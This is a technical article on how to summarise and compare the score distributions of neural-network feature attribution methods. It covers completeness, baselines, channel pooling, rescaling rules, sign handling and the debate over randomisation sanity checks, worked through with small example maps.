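# Summary statistics for comparing the score distributions of feature attribution methods

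## Attribution scores and the distributions they form

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine learning models, most often neural networks. A method takes one input and one output of a model and gives each input feature a score for its contribution to that output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. If a network labels a photograph "cat", each pixel's score indicates how strongly it supported or opposed that label. Researchers usually display these scores as a heatmap, often with red for support and blue for opposition.

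Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input and an output class and returns a vector with one attribution score per feature. The whole vector is an attribution map. Because the map depends on the class, the same photograph has one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Most methods explain the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability, so an attribution score that measures a contribution is in units of the logit.

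Attribution maps are too large to compare number by number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a 100 × 100 image, which has 10,000 features. A test on 1,000 such images yields ten million scores per method. Many papers print a few heatmaps instead, which can mislead. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) argues that people favour maps that match their expectations, even when another map reflects the network more closely.

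Ancona and colleagues compared two attribution methods on an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the digit, which looks like a sensible clue for a zero. The other method, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the output, gave a more scattered map. They then deleted pixels in the order that each map ranked them. Deleting the scattered map's top pixels changed the output faster at first, and the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions. A viewer could not have seen this in the heatmaps. The scores also can't be checked against correct ones because, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, no "perfect" scores exist for a real network.

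Attributions also depend heavily on the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering of the features. Summary statistics such as a mean or a quantile at least use every score on every input, but interpreting them requires knowing what a single score measures.

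### Sign, baseline and completeness

Signed scores distinguish support from opposition. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) interpret a positive score as evidence that the image contains the structure in question and a negative score as evidence against it. Unsigned scores keep only the absolute value, so −3 and 3 both become 3 and no later statistic can tell them apart.

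Many methods measure a feature's contribution against a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs that represents the absence of information. Common choices are a vector of zeros (a black image), the average input, a sample of training inputs or a blurred copy of the image. The choice of baseline changes the scores. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which one feature has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the target. If the model has learned this correctly, a feature value of 2 gets a score of 2 against a baseline of zero and a score of 0 against the average input. Both scores are correct, because the first measures the feature's whole contribution and the second measures its contribution beyond that of an average input.

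Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the model output minus the output at the baseline. For a model F, an input x, a baseline x′ and scores a₁ to a_d, it reads

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness is also called summation-to-delta, local accuracy and, in game theory, efficiency. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.5 then stands for half a unit of output, whereas without completeness it may only be large or small relative to its neighbours. Completeness also fixes the mean score of a map in advance.

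Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline, but it does not determine how the features share that total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input, giving scores of (1, 0), while a Shapley-based method gives (0.5, 0.5). Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

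A score of zero can have several causes. The model may not use the feature, or the feature may be at its baseline value. Positive and negative effects may have cancelled, or the method may discard negative values. A method that measures only how the model behaves near the input can also return zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient method assigns x a score of zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

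### How the main families produce their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature. A saliency map takes its absolute value, so Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients, which makes the map less grainy. Both methods measure sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly.

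Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it measures contribution rather than sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of future capital, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. The products are 105,000 and 10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as 1,000), so the order reverses, and the two scores add up to the predicted $115,000. In nonlinear models, the scores may not add up to the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this with a single ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Their unit first subtracts 10 from its input. When the input is slightly above 10, the output is almost zero, but gradient times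 input gives the feature a score slightly above 10. The difference is the unit's constant term, or bias, of −10, which gets no score because it is not a feature.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients returns the correct score of 1 on the flat function above. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for this sum.

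Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes scores, called relevance, by distributing the output value backward through the network layer by layer. In the basic rule, each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it fed forward. The total stays constant from layer to layer, but Bach and colleagues stress that this alone does not determine the scores. Take a linear classifier with two terms, 3 and −1, and an output of 2. One rule could divide the output in proportion to the terms' absolute sizes, giving scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Another could use the terms themselves as scores, 3 and −1. Both pairs sum to 2, but only the second shows that one term lowers the output. Rules in actual use differ in the same way. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) contrasts LRP-α₁β₀, which produces positive explanations, with LRP-ε, which produces signed ones. A comparison that includes LRP therefore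 needs to state which rule was used.

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it propagates differences from a reference input. It runs the network once on the reference, records every neuron's activation, and traces the difference between the actual output and the reference output back to the features. Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-zero image as the reference for handwritten digits, and the expected background frequencies of the four letters as one reference for DNA sequences. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness in networks that multiply activations with one another, such as LSTM recurrent networks.

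Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The method adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output at the moment when feature i joins. With N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the output when the model has only the features in S, the score is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that leave out i. In SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, v(S) is the expected prediction given the features in S, so the average prediction serves as the baseline. The number of orderings rules out an exact calculation for images. KernelSHAP instead fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on sampled subsets, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference inputs. LIME, an older relative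 of KernelSHAP, fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb and can lose completeness as a result.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks for images. It weights the feature maps of a late layer by the gradients of the class score, adds them up and normally sets negative results to zero. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes that the layer is conventionally the last convolutional one. The resulting map is coarse, so a count of pixels overstates how much information the distribution holds. If a 14 × 14 map covers a 224 × 224 image, the 50,176 pixel scores derive from only 196 numbers.

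Attention weights are a by-product of transformer models. Within each attention head, they give the share of a position's incoming information that comes from every other position. They use no baseline or output class and sum to 1 whatever the model predicts, though people often read them as attribution scores.

| Family | Sign | What zero means | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Signed, unless the user takes absolute values | A small change in the feature has no effect on the output (for SmoothGrad, on average near the input) | No |
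| Gradient × input | Signed | The feature's value or its gradient is zero | For linear models and for ReLU networks without biases |
| Integrated gradients | Signed | The feature equals its baseline, or its average gradient along the path is zero | Yes, apart from numerical error |
| LRP | Depends on the rule | No relevance reached the feature, or it cancelled | Scores sum to the output itself, if the rule passes on all relevance and biases take none |
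| DeepLIFT | Signed | The feature equals its reference, or its effects cancel | Yes, except with multiplicative units |
| Shapley-based | Signed | The feature's average effect on joining is zero | Yes for exact values |
| Grad-CAM | Normally non-negative | No net support at that location | No |
| Attention weights | Non-negative | The head draws nothing from that position | No |

### Three distributions

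A score depends on the feature, on the input and, for methods that use random sampling, on the run. Varying one of these while keeping the others fixed gives a distribution of scores. The across-feature distribution consists of all the scores in one map. The across-input distribution consists of one feature's scores over many inputs. Koenen and Wright, for example, plot each feature's scores over 1,000 test cases. The across-run distribution consists of one feature's scores for one input over repeated runs of a random method.

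Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanations vary across repeated runs. They computed ten explanations per input with SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME and measured the distances between the ten maps. On a dataset of dry bean measurements, the average distance for KernelSHAP fell from 0.61 with 25 samples per explanation to 0.16 with 125. The library they used defaults to 25 samples, which they judged too few for many of their models. Integrated gradients gives the same map every time for a given number of steps, so it has no across-run distribution.

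"The mean attribution" can refer to any of the three. For example, the linear model F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ has two independent features that each average 1. Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score in such a model is its weight times the difference found by taking its value minus its average. For the input (2, 0), the scores are 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

- The mean across features is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.
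- The mean of the first feature's score across inputs is 0, because values above and below the average cancel.
- The mean of the first feature's score across runs is about 3. A sampling version of SHAP might return 2.8, 2.9 and 3.3 for this same input.

All three are correct, so a reader who sees a table column headed "mean attribution" has to guess among 1, 0 and 3. Pooling adds another ambiguity, because a histogram of every pixel in every test image mixes variation between pixels with variation between images, and the reader cannot separate the two from its shape alone.

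### Three ten-feature maps

Three small attribution maps make the differences between summary statistics easy to check by hand. Each map is the distribution of scores across the ten features of one input, for which the model's output is 2 units higher than at the baseline.

| Map | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| B | 0.2 for each of the ten features |
| C | 2 for one feature, 0 for the other nine |

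Each map sums to 2, so each satisfies completeness. In Map A, positive scores totaling 9 and negative scores totaling −7 mostly cancel, leaving a prediction of 2. Map B gives every feature the same small positive score, while Map C assigns the full 2 to a single feature. Taking absolute values leaves Maps B and C unchanged but raises Map A's total from 2 to 16.

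## Putting different methods on one scale

Researchers usually can't compare the raw scores of two methods, because the scores are in different units. A gradient is measured in logits per unit of the feature. Suppose a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 and adjusts the network so that its predictions stay the same. Every gradient becomes 255 times larger, but the integrated gradients scores don't change, because the distance each pixel moves from the baseline shrinks by the same factor. A plot of the two distributions would show a difference in spread that comes from the storage format.

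Units can differ even within one study. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they knew the correct score of every pixel, and tested attribution methods on it. For integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, they measured the change in the output after the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, so the scores were in units of probability. For occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the effect, they measured the change before the softmax, so the scores were in logits.

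Raw scores from methods that satisfy completeness are directly comparable if the methods explain the same output against the same baseline. The scores then have the same units and the same sum, as in Maps A, B and C, so rescaling only loses information. Other comparisons need preprocessing. The usual order is to pool the colour channels, take absolute values if the comparison ignores sign, and then rescale.

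### Pooling the colour channels

A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and most pixel-level methods score each of them separately. Three common ways to combine the scores are to add them, keep the largest absolute value, or take the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The results can differ a lot.

| Pooling | Pixel with scores 3, −2, −1 | Pixel with scores 1, 1, 1 |
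|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 3.74 | 1.73 |

The sum ranks the second pixel higher, while the other two rules rank the first higher. Only the sum preserves both the sign and completeness. Averaging the channels gives the same ranking, but the total is a third as large. The absolute maximum and the Euclidean norm are never negative, so a researcher who uses either has already discarded the sign, perhaps unintentionally.

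Pooling also affects what a score of zero means. Under the sum, a pixel scores zero when its channel scores cancel, as in the first pixel above. Under the other two rules, it scores zero only if all three channel scores are zero. The order of operations matters too, since taking absolute values before adding gives the first pixel a score of 6 and taking them afterwards gives 0.

Papers don't always state the pooling rule separately from the method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) treats the gradient as two methods, one that takes a Euclidean norm over the channels and one that takes an average. Two papers that report results for "the gradient" may therefore have used different quantities.

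### Taking absolute values

Taking absolute values turns Map A into 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3. This is reasonable for measuring how strongly each feature affects the output in either direction, but it can hide errors.

A summary of absolute scores cannot reveal sign errors like those Zhang and colleagues found in DeepSHAP. They tested it on a network that names the most common foreground colour in an image. Pixels of that colour have a correct score of 1, pixels of the other foreground colours −1, and background pixels 0. When the researchers ignored sign, DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well enough to pass their test. It failed both when they compared positive scores only with positive pixels and when they compared negative scores only with negative pixels, because it often gave a pixel the wrong sign. Some of these errors may be due to the baseline, which was black although the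 true background was a very dark grey.

### Four ways to rescale

Most rescaling rules divide a map by some measure of its own size. In the table below, M is the largest absolute score in the map, μ the mean, s the standard deviation and q the square root of the second moment (the mean of the squared scores). The standard deviation appears twice because some researchers only divide by it, while others standardise, subtracting the mean before dividing.

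| Rescaling | Formula | Map A | Map C | A score of zero becomes | Positive to negative total in Map A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute value | aᵢ / M | −1, −0.67, −0.33, −0.33, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1 | 1, then nine zeros | 0 | 9 to 7 |
| Min-max | (aᵢ − min) / (max − min) | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83, 1, 1 | 1, then nine zeros | 0.5 in Map A, 0 in Map C | No negative scores remain |
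| Standard deviation, division only | aᵢ / s | −1.55, −1.03, −0.52, −0.52, 0, 0, 0.52, 1.03, 1.55, 1.55 | 3.33, then nine zeros | 0 | 9 to 7 |
| Standardising | (aᵢ − μ) / s | −1.65, −1.13, −0.62, −0.62, −0.10, −0.10, 0.41, 0.93, 1.44, 1.44 | 3, then nine scores of −0.33 | −0.10 in Map A, −0.33 in Map C | 1 to 1 |
| Second moment | aᵢ / q | −1.54, −1.03, −0.51, −0.51, 0, 0, 0.51, 1.03, 1.54, 1.54 | 3.16, then nine zeros | 0 | 9 to 7 |

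Dividing scores without shifting them keeps zero at zero, preserves every sign and leaves the ratio of support to opposition unchanged. Dividing by the maximum absolute value also keeps scores between −1 and 1, which is convenient for heatmaps. However, a single extreme pixel then sets the scale for the whole map, which makes the scaling unstable.

Min-max scaling moves the zero point unless the smallest score is already zero. A rescaled value of 0.5 means "no contribution" in Map A, but it would mean a contribution of 1 logit in Map C. Map A's scores of −1 become 0.33, which looks like mild support.

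Standardising also moves the zero point, and it makes the positive and negative totals equal in size in every map. Map C contains no opposing evidence, yet standardising gives nine of its ten features negative scores.

These rules all preserve the order of the features within a map, so they don't affect rank correlations, but they change comparisons of size between maps. The top feature of Map A contributes 3 logits and the top feature of Map C contributes 2, but after second-moment normalisation their scores are 1.54 and 3.16. A rescaled score gives a feature's size relative to the rest of its own map, and the scores in a map no longer sum to the change in the output.

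The sum of the scores can be informative. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replaced the weights of a trained digit classifier with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero. The paper's heatmaps do not show this because the researchers scaled each one to its own minimum and maximum. They acknowledge that this scaling destroys the information about magnitude.

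### The argument for the second moment

Binder and colleagues needed to measure how far a map moves when the network changes. A plain mean squared difference would favour whichever method produces larger numbers, so they first divided each map by the square root of its second moment:

ãᵢ = aᵢ / √((a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²) / d).

After this step, the mean squared score in every map is 1. The mean squared difference between two maps is then 0 if they are identical and 4 if one is the negative of the other. It is 2 if the products of their matching scores average zero, as they do for unrelated maps with means near zero.

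Binder and colleagues argue that zero is a better reference point than the mean, which the more common standard deviation uses. For the methods they consider, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, a score of zero is an estimate that a pixel does not contribute. They say the mean score has no particular meaning for explaining the prediction.

That last claim is slightly too strong for methods that satisfy completeness, since their mean score equals the change in the output divided by the number of features. In all three example maps the mean is 2/10 = 0.2. But the argument does not depend on that claim, because a feature with a score of 0.2 still adds 0.2 logits to the output, so it makes little sense to treat it as neutral. In map B, the extreme case, all scores equal the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and we can't divide by it. Dividing by the square root of the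 second moment instead gives every feature a score of 1.

How much the choice matters in practice follows from an identity:

second moment = variance + mean².

The divisors are therefore almost equal when the mean is small compared with the spread. The table applies this to Maps A and C and to the absolute values of Map A.

| Map | Second moment | Variance | Mean² | Square root of second moment | Standard deviation |
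|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.76 | 0.04 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Absolute values of A | 3.8 | 1.24 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 1.11 |

The two divisors differ by about half a percent for the signed Map A and by 75 percent for the unsigned version. Removing the signs lowers the standard deviation but leaves the second moment at 3.8, because squaring already removes them. Dividing by the standard deviation would therefore turn the same feature's score of 3 into 1.55 in the signed map and 2.69 in the unsigned one.

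Map C is non-negative as well, but its divisors differ by only 5 percent because its whole total comes from a single feature. The choice of divisor matters most for non-negative maps with nearly equal scores. If half the features score 0.19 and the other half 0.21, the standard deviation is 0.01, and dividing by it gives scores of 19 and 21, whereas second-moment normalisation gives about 0.95 and 1.05. The choice will hardly affect a comparison between integrated gradients and gradient times input, because their signed scores often average close to zero, but it can matter a lot when the comparison also includes broad Grad-CAM maps.

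Binder and colleagues recommend the second moment for some purposes, but they accept dividing by the maximum for heatmaps, which need a bounded range and colours that people can tell apart.

### Scaling the two signs separately

Zhang and colleagues used a different rule. They divided positive scores by the largest positive score, and negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one:

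ãᵢ = aᵢ / max(a) if aᵢ ≥ 0, and ãᵢ = aᵢ / |min(a)| if aᵢ < 0.

The researchers confined every map to the range from −1 to 1 to keep recall from exceeding 1. Their recall measure adds up the absolute scores on the relevant pixels and divides by the number of those pixels, and some methods return scores far above 1. Dividing each map by its maximum absolute value would also have worked.

Scaling positive and negative scores separately keeps zero and every sign but erases the relative strength of support and opposition. For Map A, it gives the same result as dividing by the maximum, because the extremes happen to be −3 and 3. Halving all of Map A's negative scores leaves the positive total at 9, shrinks the negative total from 7 to 3.5, and raises the sum of the map from 2 to 5.5, but separate scaling still produces the same ten numbers as it does for the original map.

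Scaling positive and negative scores separately can inflate noise. *AttributionLab* defines precision as the share of total absolute score that lies on relevant pixels. A map with a score of 10 on one relevant pixel and −0.1 on one background pixel therefore has a precision of 10/10.1, or 99 percent. After separate scaling, the scores are 1 and −1, and precision falls to 50 percent. This problem affects measures that combine the two signs. The precision of the positive scores alone does not change, because they all share one divisor.

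### Unsigned min-max scaling in a 2026 benchmark

Large comparisons still discard the sign of attribution scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained image networks, using 1,000 images. It took the absolute value of every map and then applied min-max scaling, so that all scores ran from 0 to 1. The paper gives two reasons for this. The methods produce scores on very different scales, and gradient methods return signed scores while Grad-CAM and its relatives return only positive ones. The aim was for the metrics to reflect where the scores fall in a map rather than their size.

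Methods scaled to a common range can still treat negative scores differently. Grad-CAM normally sets them to zero, whereas taking absolute values counts them as support. For Map A, setting negative scores to zero gives a total of 9, and taking absolute values gives 16. One of the benchmark's localisation tests checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. With absolute values, that pixel may be the strongest evidence against the class.

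Subtracting the minimum also changes each feature's share of the total score in maps without zeros. In the earlier map, half the features score 0.19 and half score 0.21. If the higher scores all lie on the object, the object holds 52.5 percent of the total. Min-max scaling turns the scores into 0 and 1, which raises the object's share to 100 percent. Dividing by the maximum would have left the share unchanged. The difference could matter for methods that rarely return a score near zero, because the benchmark also reports the share of total score inside the object's outline.

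### The dispute over sign in randomisation tests

The choice between signed and unsigned scores can change whether a method appears to work, most clearly in the model-randomisation test. Researchers compute a map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random values, usually from the output layer down, and compute the map again. If the two maps are very similar, the method seems to ignore what the network has learned.

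In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers and measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. They concluded that random networks produce maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. For integrated gradients, the correlation dipped at first but then held steady even when the network was severely damaged.

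Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, replied that this similarity came from two choices in the analysis, the first of which was to use absolute values. If randomisation flips the sign of many scores without changing their size, taking absolute values makes the maps identical even though the signed scores differ greatly.

The second choice concerned the baseline. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so a black baseline gives them a score of zero for any network, trained or not. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between unsigned maps. In a simulation, random positive vectors of 784 numbers, the size of a digit image, had a rank correlation above 0.8 when the same half of their entries were set to zero.

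Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the test on 50 digit images:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0.0 |

They could also explain the remaining 0.4. Every integrated gradients score includes the pixel's distance from the baseline as a factor, and this distance is the same for both networks, so bright pixels tend to get larger absolute scores even if the gradients are random. When they multiplied the images by random vectors, the average correlation was 0.42. Their reply covers only integrated gradients and one dataset of digits, and they say it does not show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

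The follow-up paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reports both signed and unsigned correlations. After they randomised several blocks of layers in a large photo classifier, the unsigned correlation for integrated gradients stayed high and the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The only methods they failed were guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and a variant of Grad-CAM that builds on it. For integrated gradients, they described a split between visual perception and numerical ranking.

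Later accounts have simplified this. Binder and colleagues write that the tests used unsigned scores and that integrated gradients passes rather than fails when the scores are signed. That describes the workshop paper better than its successor, which already included the signed result. Reporting can still be ambiguous. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean the correlation of absolute scores or the absolute value of a signed correlation. If randomisation flips signs at random, the first stays at 1 and the second falls to about 0.

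Signed scores are the right input when a method's signs carry meaning. The unsigned result still matters to people who use unsigned heatmaps, which can look convincing even for a network with random weights. But a signed correlation of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise achieves the lowest possible rank correlation among maps whose ranks are not negatively related, so a noisy method passes the randomisation test easily. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than integrated gradients on the randomisation test but substantially better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the network's output.

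They also argue that maps from before and after randomisation should be somewhat similar. If the lower layers ignore a stretch of grass, it should score near zero whatever happens to the layers above, and unsigned scores make this similarity look larger. They therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

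## Means and spreads

The mean is the simplest summary of an attribution map, but for methods that satisfy completeness it reveals nothing about how a method distributes the scores. To see why, divide both sides of the completeness equation by the number of features d:

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d) / d = (F(x) − F(x′)) / d.

The right-hand side depends only on the model, the input, the baseline and the number of features, not on the attribution scores. Two complete methods that explain the same output against the same baseline therefore produce scores with the same mean. This is why Maps A, B and C all have a mean of 0.2, although they describe very different predictions.

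Infinitely many methods satisfy completeness and so share this mean. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of them, called "path methods", which add up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, and each other path gives another method with its own scores.

Averaging over a test set doesn't help, because the average of the means is the average change in the output divided by d. A table comparing integrated gradients with DeepLIFT by mean score would show the same number for both, apart from numerical error.

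The mean, or equivalently the sum, can still be used to check for that error. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) measured how far the sum of the scores was from the sum that completeness requires, using 100 inputs. They divided the root mean square of this gap by the root mean square of the model's output. A method earned full marks if the result was below one millionth, 0.75 if it was between 0.01 and 0.05, and only 0.10 if it was between 0.5 and 0.7. For integrated gradients, a mean of 0.19 where completeness requires 0.2 suggests that the program used too few steps.

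### When the means differ

Methods can have different mean scores if they violate completeness, explain different outputs, or use different baselines. In most of these cases, the difference does not show that one method found more evidence than another.

**Plain gradients.** The sum of the gradients is the rate at which the output changes when every feature rises by the same small amount, so for an image, the mean gradient measures how the network responds to a slight brightening of the whole picture. Koenen and Wright trained a network on simulated data in which three features each add their own value to the target. The gradient method gave all three a score close to 1 on every test case. That is the correct slope, but it is the same whether the feature added 3 or nothing.

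**Grad-CAM.** Setting negative scores to zero raises the mean. Doing this to Map A would raise it from 0.2 to 0.9.

The mean score depends on the baseline and on which output is explained. Suppose the output for an image is 2 logits above the output for a black image and 5 logits above the output for a blurred copy. A method whose scores sum to this difference gives a ten-feature map a mean of 0.2 with the black baseline and 0.5 with the blurred one. Explaining a probability instead of a logit also changes the mean.

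Ancona and colleagues note that biases can take part of the relevance under LRP's ε rule. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one feature, 1 from another and 1 from its bias, for an output of 5. The two features then get scores of 3 and 1, and their mean is 2 instead of 2.5. The rule also adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero, and this absorbs some relevance too. With ε = 0.5, the features get 2.73 and 0.91, and the mean falls to 1.82. A gap between the means of LRP and integrated gradients may therefore only reflect the size of the network's biases. Researchers can keep the biases from taking relevance by training the network with all biases set to zero, as *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) notes.

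Rescaling can also create differences between means. After second-moment normalisation, Maps A, B and C have means of 0.10, 1 and 0.32, which differ only because each map is divided by a different number.

### Mean absolute score, standard deviation and cancellation

Three other statistics recover some of the information that the mean loses. The mean absolute score is the average size of a score, regardless of sign:

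(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|) / d.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The cancellation ratio compares the net total with the gross total:

|a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d| / (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|).

It is 1 if all nonzero scores have the same sign and 0 if support and opposition cancel completely.

| Map | Mean | Mean absolute score | Standard deviation | Cancellation ratio |
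|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.94 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The mean absolute score distinguishes Map A from the other two. Combined with the signed sum, it also gives the total support and total opposition. Map A's absolute scores sum to 16 and its signed scores to 2, so support totals (16 + 2)/2 = 9 and opposition totals (16 − 2)/2 = 7. But the mean absolute score can't distinguish Map B from Map C, because it doesn't depend on how many features share the total.

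The standard deviation differs between all three maps, but other maps can have the same mean and standard deviation despite very different scores. For example, a map with five scores of 0.8 and five of −0.4 sums to 2, and every score lies 0.6 from the mean of 0.2, so its mean and standard deviation match Map C's. Yet Map C has one supporting feature and no opposing ones, while half the features in the new map oppose the prediction. The mean absolute score (0.6 for the new map, 0.2 for Map C) and the cancellation ratio (0.33 for the new map, 1 for Map C) distinguish the two.

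The figures above use the number of features as the divisor. Some software divides by one less, which gives 2.04 for Map A and 0.63 for Map C. In a map with thousands of features, the two results are practically equal.

The mean absolute score and the standard deviation shrink if a map contains many irrelevant features. Adding 90 border pixels with scores of zero to Map C lowers its mean absolute score from 0.2 to 0.02 and its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.2, although the explanation is the same. The cancellation ratio stays at 1. Multiplying a whole map by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio either, so researchers can use it to compare methods whose scores have different units.

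The ratio depends on how finely the features divide the input. Suppose a researcher merges Map A's ten features into five pairs by adding their scores. Pairing neighbours in the order listed gives −5, −2, 0, 3 and 6, and the ratio stays at 0.125. Pairing the first feature with the last, the second with the second-last and so on gives 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the ratio rises to 1. Maps of pixels, patches and words therefore aren't comparable on this measure, and neither are pixel maps before and after a researcher sums the colour channels.

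A low ratio can come from real opposing evidence or from noise. For example, adding 1 to half of Map B's scores and subtracting 1 from the other half gives five scores of 1.2 and five of −0.8. The sum is still 2, but the ratio drops from 1 to 0.2 and the mean absolute score rises from 0.2 to 1. The ratio can also be near zero because the output barely differs from its value at the baseline, which makes the numerator close to zero whatever the individual scores are.

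A ratio of 1 is equally ambiguous because some methods cannot return negative scores. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, an LRP rule that passes on only positive relevance gave zero wherever gradient times input gave a negative score. The rule's ratio would be 1 for every input, including those where features lowered the output.

The mean absolute score, the standard deviation and the cancellation ratio take little computation and together distinguish all the maps above. However, only the standard deviation separates Map B from Map C, and concentration indices measure that difference more directly.

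### Global importance across inputs

Researchers also average a feature's scores over many inputs to estimate its importance to the whole model. For SHAP, the signed average is useless for this purpose because it is zero for every feature, in nonlinear models as well as in the earlier linear one. The expected output given any set of known features, averaged over the whole population, equals the average prediction, so revealing one more feature changes the expected output by zero on average. Approximate versions can deviate from this, but the Shapley-based scores that Koenen and Wright plotted did centre on zero for every feature.

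The usual solution is to average the absolute scores. With φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the score of feature j on input i, the global importance of feature j over n inputs is

Iⱼ = (|φⱼ⁽¹⁾| + |φⱼ⁽²⁾| + … + |φⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾|) / n.

The guide to the bar plot in the SHAP software library uses this definition. Lundberg and colleagues report that importance defined this way was better at selecting the features that matter than two older measures, gain and permutation. Gain is the total improvement from every split on a feature in a tree model, and permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled.

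They also point out that a single number mixes up how large an effect is with how common it is. They trained a model to predict the risk of death from 79 features of 14,407 people in a US health survey of the 1970s. Being a man rather than a woman raised the predicted log hazard (the logarithm of the death rate) by about 0.6, roughly as much as seven extra years of age. Sex affects everyone's prediction, so it ranked second in global importance, after age. Blood protein had a low global importance, although a high level greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

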